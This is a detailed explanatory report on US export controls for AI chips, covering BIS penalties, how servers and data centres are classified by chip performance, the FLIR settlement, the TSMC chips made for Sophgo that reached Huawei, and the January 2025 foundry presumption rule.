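The maximum civil penalty for each violation is $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The dollar figure comes from eCFR's *§ 6.3 Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*. It would normally have risen in 2026, but a government shutdown interrupted the collection of inflation data, and the White House budget office (OMB) kept the 2025 amounts in its memo *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*. Willful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, according to *Export Controls Without Borders* (2026).

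Twice the value becomes the larger figure once a transaction exceeds about $187,000, which is less than the price of many eight-chip AI servers. Most cases settle for less than the maximum. In BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 766*, its guidelines for settlements, the agency sets a base amount according to whether the case is "egregious" and whether the company disclosed the violation voluntarily. For a server worth $250,000, the upper limits of the base amount would be:

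| | Not egregious | Egregious |
|---|---|---|
| **Company disclosed it** | $125,000 | $250,000 |
| **BIS learned of it another way** | $250,000 | $500,000 |

BIS then adjusts the amount for aggravating and mitigating factors, up to the legal maximum. It can also deny a company the right to export, which could hurt a server distributor more than the fine.

One wrong ECCN can produce several violations. In one example from the guidelines, an exporter accidentally misclassifies an item, ships it without the required licence and files a declaration with the wrong ECCN and licence code. The exporter has committed three violations, one for the shipment and two for the false statements. If a case settles before formal charges reach a judge, BIS generally charges only the most serious violation in each transaction, but it reserves the right to pursue all of them if the case goes further.

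Recent penalties have been large, though the best-known ones mainly concern sales to restricted companies. In February 2026, BIS's head of enforcement testified that a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials, which makes chip manufacturing equipment, was the statutory maximum (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026). If BIS calculated that maximum as twice the value of the sales, the sales came to about $126 million. In June, the German company Bosch agreed to pay $36 million over $72 million in sales to Huawei (Morales, 2026, *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales*).

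Congress may raise the maximum fine. BIS's enforcement head told Congress that existing fines were too low to deter violations, according to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*. The Office of Congressman Keith Self's *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement* (2025) announces a bill that would raise the fixed maximum to $1.2 million and the value-based limit to four times the value of the transaction. A House committee approved the bill 44 to 0 in April 2026, according to Congress Docket's *H.R. 5853* (2025). The maximum for the $250,000 server would rise from $500,000 to $1.2 million.

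### How much good faith helps

None of the factors in BIS's guidelines specifically covers an exporter that relied on its supplier's classification. Such an exporter has to make its case under the more general factors, several of which could help.

BIS acknowledges that many apparent violations result from "a good-faith misinterpretation" or simple carelessness. If there are no aggravating factors, it often closes such cases with no action or a warning letter. It also says it will take into account that one mistaken classification can lead to many violations, so a distributor that used the same wrong code on 200 shipments wouldn't necessarily be treated as a habitual offender. A good compliance programme counts in a company's favour, as does evidence that BIS would probably have granted a licence.

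Under the guidelines, however, BIS also asks whether a company had reason to know of a violation from "all readily available information" and with reasonable due diligence. For a well-known chip, that information includes a public datasheet and independent reviews. An exporter that checked the supplier's ECCN against these sources and found no conflict would be in a fairly strong position. One that accepted a low TPP from an unknown designer, with no datasheet or explanation, would have less evidence of due diligence.

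BIS considers whether a company arranged its business to avoid knowledge, or had legitimate reasons for an arrangement that made knowledge difficult or impossible. A contract that stops a foundry from analysing its customer's layout could fit either case. Protecting the customer's trade secrets is a legitimate reason, but the contract would be harder to defend if the foundry had already seen signs that the customer was lying.

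BIS also weighs an item's sensitivity and the potential harm to national security, which are the reasons it controls AI chips. An honest mistake over a shipment of AI servers to China may therefore bring a larger penalty than an equally honest mistake over laboratory equipment. Good faith mostly affects how BIS responds and how large a penalty it seeks, but it doesn't make an unlicensed shipment lawful.

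An exporter that discovers a supplier's false figure after shipping has strong reasons to report it. Voluntary disclosure halves the maximum base penalty, while deliberately hiding a significant violation is an aggravating factor. But the exporter may never discover the error, because it rarely has a commercial reason to test a chip it has already sold.

### The FLIR Systems settlement

The settlement with FLIR Systems is a rare public case about the technical information behind a classification. It concerned an uncooled focal plane array, the heat-sensing chip inside a thermal camera. The US government had generally treated such arrays as military items under the State Department's stricter rules. In April 2013, FLIR asked the government to rule that its new array fell under the EAR and to assign it an ECCN.

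Officials had worried since their first meetings with FLIR in November 2012 that someone could adapt the array for weapon sights. FLIR replied that it had developed an encrypted "handshake" that made the array useless without FLIR's own camera electronics. In October 2013, BIS asked the company to confirm that the array could operate only with those electronics, and a senior member of its trade compliance staff did so. FLIR had never produced a working version of the handshake, and it later made cameras without one.

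FLIR also told the government that it had designed the array specifically for commercial smartphones. Internally, it was planning other products, including a camera for miniature reconnaissance drones. It took a pre-production camera to a London defence show in September 2013, while officials were still considering the request. After the government granted the ruling that December, FLIR made its first sale of cameras with the array to a Norwegian defence customer, for use in such drones.

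The case came to light because FLIR disclosed it several years later. In the 2021 settlement it admitted both charges of misrepresentation, paid $307,922 and agreed to two audits. In its press release, BIS (2021) called the violation "egregious". The sum was probably based on the guidelines, which allowed up to half the maximum penalty for each egregious violation that a company disclosed itself. The 2020 maximum for one violation was $307,922 under the emergency-powers law that then applied, so two violations at half the maximum come to exactly that amount.

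The FLIR case shows how hard it is to check a manufacturer's account. The Departments of State, Commerce and Defense all took part in the review, had doubts from the start, and asked FLIR the right question in writing, but they still didn't discover that the handshake feature didn't work. A server distributor with a doubtful datasheet has much less technical expertise than those departments and no power to investigate. The case doesn't show how BIS would treat an exporter that innocently repeated a supplier's error, because FLIR was the manufacturer and made its statements directly to the government.

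FLIR's claim about smartphones also resembles the question of whether a company "designed or marketed" an AI chip for data centres, because much of the evidence in both cases is in the company's internal plans. The government upheld FLIR's classification in 2018, after learning that some of the statements behind it were inaccurate. It penalised FLIR for the misrepresentation, whether or not an honest application would have produced a different ECCN.

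Makers can also misapply the rules to their own products. In February 2026 the same business, now part of Teledyne, agreed to pay $1 million over 19 alleged violations that it had disclosed voluntarily, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Fines Teledyne FLIR $1 Million for Unlicensed China-Related Thermal Camera Exports* (2026). Some of the alleged violations involved cameras made abroad, and whether the EAR apply to such cameras depends partly on the value of their American parts. BIS found in its *Teledyne FLIR LLC Order* that the company had undervalued its own components and so wrongly concluded that certain cameras were outside the regulations. A buyer that asked the manufacturer, as BIS advises, could have received a wrong answer, even though the manufacturer had the best information.

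### Whether the duty falls on the right company

Lawyers and economists often argue that liability should fall on whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost, an idea associated with the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. This principle is difficult to apply to export licensing because the exporter usually knows most about the buyer, while the designer knows most about the chip.

There is a good case for making the exporter responsible for the final decision. The decision depends partly on the buyer, and the exporter is the last company that can stop the shipment. BIS couldn't realistically classify every item before it shipped, and most goods don't need BIS to classify them. If a designer could take full responsibility by signing a form, exporters would have little reason to question an implausible answer from the designer.

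Liability without proof of knowledge also puts pressure on suppliers. A server company that faces a large penalty can refuse to buy chips without a TPP calculation and insist on compensation if the figure is false. This works best for companies with bargaining power, such as large buyers. A foundry can usually turn down a small design firm's order, but a reseller with one used server can't make Nvidia sign an agreement.

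However, pressure on exporters can't give them information that doesn't exist yet. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents American chip companies, made this objection to the January 2025 rule for foundries and packaging companies. In some cases, the rule required a foundry to get a statement about the finished chip from an approved packaging company before sending that company the wafers. The association argued that the packaging company couldn't accurately attest to a product it hadn't yet received, packaged or examined. Although the association has an interest in lighter rules, the order of these steps is a real problem.

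Pressure on the exporter is also least effective against deliberate deception. A dishonest designer can supply a calculation, a datasheet and a signed certificate, all based on the same false clock speed. The exporter's file then looks as complete as it would if the designer were honest. The exporter also wants the sale, so it has a reason to accept paperwork that a more suspicious company might question.

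The burden on exporters has been growing. According to BIS, the November 2026 rule requires data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence on their customers", including on direct and indirect ownership. This makes sensible use of what exporters can learn about buyers, but it won't tell them a chip's TPP. *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that government training and outreach have slowed as penalties rise. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) likewise describes a Commerce Department that emphasises enforcement and engages less with industry.

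The current allocation of responsibility is therefore sound for destinations and customers, and tolerable for well-known chips whose performance is public and far from any threshold. It is weak for an unfamiliar chip close to a threshold, because the exporter is liable for a figure it can neither calculate nor verify. Extending the duty to share technical information beyond routed transactions would be a modest improvement. A designer would then have to give any exporter of its chips the TPP, the die area and the calculation behind them. That would help the reseller in California, whose email went unanswered, but a foundry whose customer is lying would also need some way to check the information.

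## Classifying boards, servers and data centres built from other companies' chips

A company that builds AI servers knows its own firmware, power supplies and network cards, but the server's classification depends mostly on how fast its chips are, and the company relies on the chip designer for that information. The November 2026 rule put data centre operators in a similar position, because they may now have to add up the TPP of hundreds of chips that other companies designed.

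### One controlled chip is enough

Entry 4A090 covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain chips in 3A090. An assembly with at least one 3A090.a chip falls under 4A090.a, and an assembly whose most powerful chip is in 3A090.b falls under 4A090.b. A server with seven unrestricted processors and one H100 is therefore a 4A090.a item, and so is a circuit board whose only notable part is an H100.

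A server is outside 4A090 if none of its chips reaches a 3A090 threshold, however high their combined TPP. Nvidia's H20 has a TPP of about 2,368, so eight of them total about 18,944, more than one H100 (15,830). A server with eight H20s is still outside 4A090 because no single H20 reaches a threshold.

A server that encrypts data may instead belong in the ".z" paragraph of 5A002 (encryption products) or 5A992 (mass-market encryption products). BIS's special instructions for licence applications, *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748*, list seven entries with a .z paragraph: 3A001 (electronics); 4A003, 4A004 and 4A005 (computers); and 5A002, 5A004 and 5A992 (information security). If an application includes both computer and information security items, the applicant must file it under information security.

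The subdivisions of the .z paragraphs follow the bands of 3A090. For example, a rule summary on the legal news site JD Supra groups 5A992.z.1 with 3A090.a and 4A090.a. To arrive at "5A992.z.1", an integrator therefore combines its own knowledge of how its server handles encryption with the band its chips are in, which it has to copy.

A mistake about the chips is usually more serious than using the wrong code for the server. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains that BIS applies its licence requirement for companies with Chinese parents to 3A090, 4A090 and the .z items as one group. An exporter that writes 4A090.a instead of 5A992.z.1 has the wrong code but still knows that the server is in the group. If the designer has understated the TPP, the exporter may not realise that the server is in the group.

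### What the integrator adds

The integrator knows how many chips are in the server, which version of the chip it bought, and whether it is advertising the server to data centres. Nvidia has sold the H100 both as a module for dense servers and as a plug-in card. The card's original specifications give a TPP of about 12,100, almost a quarter less than the module's. Both are far above the 3A090.a threshold, so the difference doesn't affect the classification, but it matters when someone has to add up TPP.

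An integrator's location can also add licensing requirements. Since Malaysia joined the licensing list in November, a server plant there has needed a licence or an exception to receive controlled chips. According to Faegre Drinker (2025), the exception for Advanced Compute Manufacturing covers shipments to private companies outside the arms-embargoed countries if the items' final use is development, production or storage. It excludes companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in one of those countries or Macau. A finished server sent to a Malaysian customer's data centre is no longer held for production, so the integrator needs another authorisation.

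### When TPP adds up

Whether an exporter adds up the TPP of several pieces of silicon depends on where they are and why it is counting:

| Situation | Add up the TPP? |
|---|---|
| Several dies in one package | Yes, because the package counts as one chip |
| Several packages on a board or in a server | Not for classification |
| A server in a licence application | Yes, across all its chips |
| A data centre that serves companies based in D:5 countries or Macau | Yes, across the computing power it provides to them, including at linked sites |

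The same dies can have different classifications under the first two rows. Suppose a data-centre die has a TPP of 2,300 and an area of 800 mm², which gives a performance density of 2.9. On its own, the die is outside 3A090. Two of these dies in separate packages on one board are also outside it, but two in the same package make one chip with a TPP of 4,600 and the same density, and that chip is in 3A090.b.

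Dies in one package can exchange data faster and with less energy than dies in separate packages, which is an engineering reason to treat the two designs differently. But TPP doesn't measure the speed or energy use of data exchange, and both designs have the same peak rate. An integrator that receives packaged chips also can't tell from the outside whether the stated TPP covers the whole package or only one die.

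From the sum in a licence application, BIS can see how much computing power would be exported. The entry for a server with eight H100 modules would be about 126,643. BIS also required a purchase order for items in the top band and said it would generally limit the licence to the quantity ordered.

### The threshold of 12,000,000

The November 2026 rule sets a threshold of 12,000,000 aggregate TPP for computing power that a data centre provides to companies that are based in D:5 countries or Macau, or have an ultimate parent there. That equals the TPP of 758.03 H100s, so the 759th chip would cross the threshold. An operator would probably count in servers of eight chips, and the 95th server would cross it.

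The designer's precise figure for the H100 matters here in a way it didn't for classification, because even an error of 2% changes how many chips an operator can provide:

| Error in the TPP figure | H100s the operator thinks it can provide | Actual aggregate TPP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 758 | 11,999,443 |
| 2% too low | 773 | 12,236,899 |
| 10% too low | 842 | 13,329,197 |
| Half the true value | 1,516 | 23,998,886 |
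| Twice the true value | 379 | 5,999,722 |

The last two rows show the factor-of-two errors that are easy to make when calculating TPP. Rounding can also matter. Nvidia's datasheet gives 1,979 trillion sparse 16-bit operations per second. Half of that is 989.5 trillion, slightly more than the 989.4 trillion used above. At the higher rate, 758 chips have an aggregate TPP of 12,000,656, just over the threshold.

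A sensible operator would leave a margin below 758 chips, and one that stayed 10% below the threshold could ignore small errors in the figures for a well-known product. The margin gives less protection with an unfamiliar chip, and none if an understated figure puts the chip outside 3A090. The control applies only to items in 3A090 (except HBM), 4A090 and the .z paragraphs, so the operator would then see no reason to count the chip.

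Deciding which chips to count may be harder than finding their TPP. Morrison Foerster say the sum can include "linked data centers", meaning those networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two sites that each provide 400 H100s to the same Chinese company would exceed the threshold only if their chips were added together. In its introduction to the rule, BIS refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another, which leaves some doubt whether two unrelated Chinese customers with 400 chips each would be counted together. Morrison Foerster suggest that companies comment on the threshold and how the sum is calculated.

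The exact TPP figure hardly matters for large deals. Morales (2026) reports in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* that ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, got access to the chips at a Norwegian data centre. At a TPP of about 36,000 each, they total at least 72 million, six times the threshold. The customer's identity was much less obvious, because the British cloud company Nscale had signed the contract with a Singaporean subsidiary called Spring, and Nscale's filings for a US share listing didn't mention ByteDance directly. Whether the rule applies could also depend on the software, since it exempts commercial recommender systems such as those social media companies use.

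Operators already above the threshold when BIS published the rule have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence if they want to continue. Normally, a foreign product with only a small share of controlled American content can fall outside the EAR under the *de minimis* rule. Morrison Foerster notes that integrators outside the United States can't rely on this rule if they know the product will go to such a data centre.

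### Which reporting duties remain

Several other requirements to count TPP no longer apply. The AI Diffusion Rule's licence exception for small amounts of computing power allowed each recipient up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. Exporters had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3,200,000 TPP or more. The rule also limited the aggregate TPP of approved data centre companies. BIS removed the exception and the data centre programme in November, according to Gayed (2026), *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter.

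Three duties need separate treatment:

- **Reports on shipments to American companies in the five newly listed countries:** this duty is new, and Gayed dates the first monthly reporting cycle to 1 December 2026.
- **Foundry reports:** BIS's *Part 743* requires foundries to report on certain chips they make for authorized designers. This duty comes from a separate rule of January 2025, which BIS amended in November but didn't rescind, so it appears to survive.
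- **Aggregate TPP in licence applications:** the August 2026 instructions also told applicants how to deal with national TPP quotas, which no longer exist. That part is obsolete. Gayed's list of deletions doesn't mention the basic requirement to state the TPP, so applicants should assume that it still applies until they have checked the amended text.

### Adjusted peak performance

Computer makers were asking chip companies for export figures long before AI chips became an issue. Since 2006, the main US measure of a conventional computer's power has been adjusted peak performance (APP), which replaced a measure from the early 1990s called composite theoretical performance. To calculate it, an exporter takes each processor's peak rate for floating-point operations on numbers of at least 64 bits, multiplies it by a weight, and adds up the results:

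APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is the rate in trillions of operations per second. W is 0.9 for a vector processor, which applies one instruction to many numbers at once, and 0.3 for any other. The result is in weighted teraFLOPS.

APP covers the whole computer, so many slow processors can add up to a high APP, whereas 4A090 depends on the computer's most powerful chip. The two also count different calculations, because APP excludes those on numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which make up most of an AI chip's work.

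A computer maker knows how many processors it installed but not necessarily how many 64-bit operations each can do per cycle, so it has to ask the chip designer. On Texas Instruments' support forum, for example, a user named Uchikoshi wrote that a customer wanted the APP of two embedded processors, the AM6526 and AM6546. The respondent asked whether APP meant the export measure, then calculated the figure from the design of the processor cores.

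The AM6526 has two main cores that run at 800 MHz. Each can do one 64-bit multiply-accumulate per cycle, which counts as two operations, and neither is a vector processor for 64-bit numbers:

2 cores × 2 operations × 0.3 × 0.8 billion cycles = 0.96 billion, or 0.00096 weighted teraFLOPS

Two smaller cores brought the total to about 0.00104. The AM6546, with four main cores, came to about 0.002. These values are so low that even a large error would not have changed an export decision. Still, the customer was relying on an informal answer that had passed through at least one other person. The reply did include the calculation, which a buyer doesn't get with a bare ECCN.

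Large chip makers found a more efficient way to handle such requests. Intel, for example, has long published tables of APP values for its processors, presumably to avoid answering each request separately. The designers of AI chips could do the same for TPP, listing the number format, the clock speed and the date of the rule beside each value. This would prevent many honest mistakes, though a dishonest designer could publish a false table.

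BIS also asked for more evidence about APP than about TPP. The August 2026 instructions required anyone applying to send computers to Country Group D:1, which includes China, to attach specifications and brochures corroborating their data. For TPP, BIS only encouraged applicants to show how they got the figure.

### Checking with the chips in hand

A large integrator can test the performance figures on a datasheet. It often gets samples before a chip goes on sale, and its engineers can run large matrix multiplications on them. A result above the stated TPP would show that the figure is too low, but a result below it proves much less, because the chip may have a faster number format or a higher clock limit that the integrator doesn't know about.

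Integrators already test chips on arrival to find ones that are too slow. Comparing the fastest result with the stated TPP would add little to the cost, and would catch a designer who had left an obvious amount of performance out of the datasheet, but not one who had left out 2%.

Resellers seldom have any of these advantages. A distributor may never open the box, and breaking open a chip to measure the die would destroy the product. Even running a benchmark is difficult for a small firm, because an eight-H100 server can draw about 10 kilowatts, more than an ordinary office circuit can supply. These obstacles matter most when an accelerator is unfamiliar and has no published figures.

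Official guidance hasn't filled this gap. BIS acknowledged in January 2025 that commenters had often asked for more detail on how to confirm that a chip is below the thresholds. Its response focused on foundries, and the new presumptions and vetting procedures did little to help a company selling one used server. A cautious reseller could treat the server as controlled and apply for a licence, but BIS asks for the aggregate TPP in the application.

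## The chips TSMC made for Sophgo

In October 2024, news outlets reported that TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart and analyses them, had found a die made by TSMC inside a Huawei AI processor. US rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei without a licence since 2020. TSMC had apparently made the die for another customer, a Chinese chip designer called Sophgo. People often cite the case as an example of a customer deceiving a foundry. The public evidence that someone hid the real buyer is much better than the evidence that someone hid the chip's performance.

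### From the order to the teardown

TSMC made Huawei's first large AI chip, the Ascend 910, before the 2020 restrictions cut Huawei off. When its successor, the Ascend 910B, appeared, some reports said it was made by SMIC, China's leading foundry.

Sophgo was a little-known company with ties to Bitmain, which makes bitcoin-mining machines. According to an August letter to BIS from the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), in 2023 and 2024 TSMC produced about $500 million worth of wafers for Sophgo, which ordered them as if for its own products and then diverted them to Huawei.

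The affair became public in October 2024, when the news site The Information reported that the Commerce Department was investigating whether TSMC had made phone or AI chips for Huawei. TSMC replied that it would act promptly if it had reason to suspect a problem, according to Taipei Times (2024). BIS officials had met TSMC executives in the middle of that month. An unnamed source said in a later Taipei Times (2024) report that they discussed whether third parties might be giving China access to restricted technology, but did not discuss the TechInsights analysis.

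Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) first reported the teardown on 22 October. TechInsights had taken apart a Huawei accelerator card, which Heise's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei* identifies as the Atlas 300T A2. Huawei responded that it had "never launched the 910B chip".

In its 2024 annual report, TSMC disclosed that in October 2024 it had told the US and Taiwanese authorities that one type of chip it made for a customer might have gone to a restricted company or into that company's product. This account makes it unlikely that TSMC made the chips before the restrictions took effect, an innocent explanation raised by Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC*. Reuters reported that TSMC notified the authorities only after TechInsights had made its finding.

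TSMC also stopped shipping to Sophgo. Sophgo denied any direct business relationship with Huawei, investigated internally and sent TSMC a report meant to clear its name, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*. In November, the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China any AI chips made on 7-nanometre or more advanced processes.

In January 2025, the US government put Sophgo on the Entity List, a list of restricted companies that also includes Huawei. To list a company, the government needs only reasonable cause to believe that it threatens US interests, not a court finding.

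### How many dies Huawei received

TSMC and Sophgo haven't published the number of dies, and outside estimates range from 2 million to nearly 3 million. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* gives the lower figure. Reuters quoted the higher one from Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, in an article republished by Claims Journal (2025). SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, has an estimate similar to Heim's.

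| Estimate | Who made it | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2 million | Government officials, speaking to CSIS | Not given; CSIS adds "if true" |
| Nearly 3 million | Lennart Heim | Chips that matched Sophgo's design and "likely" reached Huawei |
| More than 2.9 million | SemiAnalysis | Its own data |

The estimates don't conflict, since "more than 2 million" is a minimum. But they may not be independent, because analysts in this small field read each other's work and talk to some of the same people.

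Either number means a very large order. CSIS gives the area of the Ascend 910B die as 665.61 mm² and estimates that about 80 fit on a wafer. If TSMC's version was the same size, 2 million dies would take about 25,000 wafers and 2.9 million about 36,000, even if every die worked.

Huawei could use the dies in more than one product. Its later Ascend 910C has two of them in one package, and CSIS's industry sources said that about 75% of these chips survived packaging. If Huawei had saved every die for the 910C, even the lower estimate of 2 million dies would yield about 750,000 working chips. That is more than Huawei's entire 2025 output of the 910C, which SemiAnalysis put at 653,000.

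A second teardown supports the idea of a stockpile. In October 2025, TechInsights announced that it had found TSMC dies and older HBM in several samples of the 910C, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). TSMC replied that this was the die TechInsights had analysed a year earlier, not a newer one, and that it had since halted production and sales, according to Notebookcheck, which quotes the reply. The samples show that Huawei kept building new processors with dies it already had after shipments stopped in 2024, but there are too few samples to show how many more dies it has.

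### The investigation

In April 2025, two unnamed people told Reuters that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle a Commerce Department investigation. They based the figure on the legal maximum of twice the value of the transactions, which implies sales of at least $500 million. That matches the House committee's figure for the wafers. But the committee took its figure from SemiAnalysis, and both numbers could come from the same sources.

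A settlement could be much smaller than the maximum. In 2023, Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling Huawei more than $1.1 billion in hard drives, or about 27% of the sales. At that rate, TSMC would pay about $136 million on $500 million in sales. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised in March 2025 to seek "a dramatic increase" in fines, and Applied Materials paid the maximum in February 2026.

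In August 2026, the House committee's chairman still described the penalty as "potential", and no charge or settlement had become public by early December. Notebookcheck's statement that TSMC "got fined $1 billion" therefore appears to be wrong.

The lack of news is weak evidence about what the investigators have found. In a November 2026 statement about a different chip case, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said they don't usually comment on ongoing investigations. The Commerce Department typically starts a penalty case by sending the company a proposed charging letter. A letter to TSMC would probably list the shipments and their value, and might clear up much of what is still uncertain.

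### What Sophgo told TSMC

TSMC needed a licence to make chips for Huawei, whatever their performance. It also needed one to make certain advanced chips for any customer in China. Sophgo could therefore have lied about who the chips were for, how powerful they were, or both.

There is strong evidence that the end user was misrepresented. Reuters's sources said that the chip Sophgo ordered matched the one in Huawei's processor. Two companies don't independently design the same AI die, so the design very probably came from Huawei. An unnamed Taiwanese official acknowledged to The New York Times that the chips "ended up in the hands of Huawei". The orders aren't public and Sophgo denies the connection, so it is still an inference that Sophgo knowingly acted as a front, though it is hard to think of another explanation that fits.

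The evidence that Sophgo gave a false performance figure is much weaker. The House committee argues in its letter that, before the rules changed in January 2025, Chinese companies or their fronts "could simply lie" to foundries about a chip's specifications as well as its end user. This describes what was possible under the old rules but doesn't establish which figure Sophgo gave. BIS may have been alluding to this case when it warned about misstated performance that month, but no public document gives a TPP that Sophgo claimed or shows that TSMC asked for one.

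Huawei's rating of the 910C can be used to estimate how far Sophgo would have had to understate the die's performance. Huawei rates the two-die package at about 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 12,800, or 6,400 for each die, and a performance density of about 9.6. Each die alone was well over the 3A090.a thresholds in force since November 2023.

- **If Sophgo described a data-centre chip:** it would have had to claim a TPP below about 2,130, a third of the real figure, to take a die of this size out of 3A090.
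- **If it described a chip for another market:** any TPP below 4,800 would have been enough, which means understating the performance by just over 25%.

The second story would have been easier to tell. A company could, for example, describe a large die as a processor for video analysis or desktop workstations and choose a modest clock speed. It is unknown whether Sophgo did anything like this.

Sophgo may not have needed to lie about performance at first. Until November 2023, 3A090 covered only chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. If the die's connections were slower than that, TSMC could have correctly classified it as outside 3A090 and shipped it to Sophgo without needing a licence under that entry. The shipments would still have been unlawful if they were for Huawei. The shipping dates therefore matter, but the public doesn't know how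 many dies TSMC shipped before the change.

### What TSMC could see

TSMC knew the process, the die area and the number of wafers, and could have estimated the transistor count from the layout. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* puts that count in the "tens of billions" and argues that it should probably have raised alarms, because such a chip is difficult and expensive to develop and the customer was a little-known company.

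A comparison with a chip TSMC already made gives a rough idea of what TSMC could have inferred. Nvidia's A100, which TSMC made on a 7-nanometre process, has 54.2 billion transistors on 826 mm². At the same density, a 666 mm² die would have about 44 billion. The A100 has a TPP of 4,992, which gives a performance density of 6.04. A 666 mm² data-centre AI chip with the same performance density would have had a TPP of about 4,000 and would also have been in 3A090.a.

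That comparison can't settle the classification, because a network switch or a server processor can be just as big and have a much lower TPP. But the layout probably offered another clue, since a die that works with HBM needs a wide, distinctive interface for each memory stack. A foundry could recognise these interfaces without knowing what the rest of the circuit does or who would attach the memory.

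The exact transistor count for Sophgo's die isn't public, so it is uncertain whether the die triggered BIS's red flag based on that count. An older red flag, a customer with no use for the product, fits less well because Sophgo designed AI chips, so an order for one wasn't strange in itself. The size of the order was stranger, given how little known the company was.

TSMC may have had one more clue in its own files. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, wrote that Sophgo's chip closely resembled the original Ascend 910. If so, TSMC could have found this by comparing the new layout with one it had received from Huawei years before. But foundries have good reason not to search one customer's confidential designs while working for another, and it isn't known whether TSMC's contracts allowed such a comparison.

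### A deceived foundry or an incurious one

In its defence, TSMC states in its annual report that its role in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" into how others use its chips (Taipei Times, 2025). Tom's Hardware partly agrees, because a foundry can't tell from a design who originally developed it. The Cipher Brief cites testimony to Congress that Huawei used shell companies to trick TSMC into making about 2 million dies. The $500 million order was large for Sophgo but only about 0.3% of TSMC's revenue over the two years, so it may have received less attention than its size would suggest.

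Heim thinks TSMC could have known better. He believes the design was for AI, so TSMC shouldn't have made it for a company headquartered in China, especially given the risk of diversion to Huawei.

Heim's argument is more convincing for shipments after November 2023. TSMC's limited view of the supply chain may explain why it didn't find Huawei, but Sophgo was openly a Chinese company. TSMC would have needed a licence to ship it a die covered by 3A090 even if everything Sophgo said about the end user had been true. TSMC had to know the die's performance to decide whether 3A090 covered it, and the die's size, process and layout gave it ample reason to demand a detailed calculation from Sophgo.

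Asking Sophgo might not have been enough, because it could have given a false clock speed or number of active units, and TSMC couldn't have disproved either from the layout. TSMC may also have asked and received a convincing answer. The physical evidence supports the claim that TSMC should have been suspicious, but not that it knew the die was controlled.

TechInsights could do the teardown only once it had a finished Huawei product, and by then TSMC had already shipped large numbers of dies. US officials may have had their own suspicions, since The Information reported their investigation before the teardown became news. But the first public physical evidence came from a private laboratory outside the supply chain.

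TSMC has since become more cautious. In early 2025 it cut ties with PowerAIR, a Singaporean customer, after an internal investigation, according to Tom's Hardware. The US government put PowerAIR on the Entity List after the South China Morning Post reported concerns that the company might have helped to divert TSMC's chips to Huawei. The government responded more broadly with the foundry presumption of January 2025, under which a foundry can no longer treat a die like Sophgo's as uncontrolled merely because the customer says so.

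## Presuming a chip is controlled until its transistor count is attested

Since 31 January 2025, a foundry or packaging company that ships an advanced logic chip has had to presume that the chip is a data-centre AI chip under 3A090.a. Unless a vetted designer vouches for the chip, the company can overcome this presumption only with a transistor count. A count is easier to check than TPP, but it only roughly indicates what a chip can do. Some laptop processors exceed the basic limit of 30 billion transistors, yet Google has trained a large language model on a chip with 22 billion.

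### Why BIS stopped accepting the customer's word

BIS had already tried to help foundries spot suspicious orders. In October 2023 it introduced Red Flag 19, which covered any chip with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM, or any computer or assembly containing such a chip. These items were highly likely to need a licence, whatever the customer said about their performance. As with any red flag, the foundry had to resolve the doubt before shipping.

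By January 2025, BIS had concluded that the red flag wasn't enough. Chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could meet the 3A090 thresholds, and the red flag didn't help foundries identify them. The die that TSMC made for Sophgo, with an estimated 44 billion transistors, was probably one of these chips. The red flag also didn't cover dies kept just under 50 billion transistors for another company to package into something more powerful.

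The red flag had two further weaknesses. It depended on HBM, which a foundry may know nothing about if it doesn't package the chip. And a foundry that found an order suspicious would naturally ask the customer who had placed it, who might not answer truthfully.

BIS also cited shell companies and intermediaries that had tried to get around the controls, and the difficulty of checking a chip's performance from a layout file. It decided that a foundry or packaging company could no longer confirm a chip's ECCN solely on the word of the end user or another party to the deal. It replaced a warning sign that called for judgement with what it called "objective, bright-line rules".

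### How the presumption works

A company shipping a chip can work through the rule in this order:

1. **Check whether the rule applies to the company.** Only foundries and packaging companies have to make the presumption. An integrator or reseller classifies its products in the ordinary way.
2. **Check how the foundry made the chip.** The rule covers logic chips made on a 16/14-nanometre process or a more advanced one, and any logic chip with non-planar transistors. That includes many chips for phones, cars and network equipment.
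3. **Presume two things about the chip.** It meets the 3A090.a thresholds, and its designer intended or marketed it for data centres. Without the second part, a foundry could often have used the exemption for chips with a TPP below 4,800 that aren't for data centres.
4. **Look for an attestation that overcomes the presumption.** An approved or authorized designer can attest to the chip's TPP and performance density. Otherwise, a foundry that packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, can attest to its transistor count. So can an approved packaging company that does the packaging.
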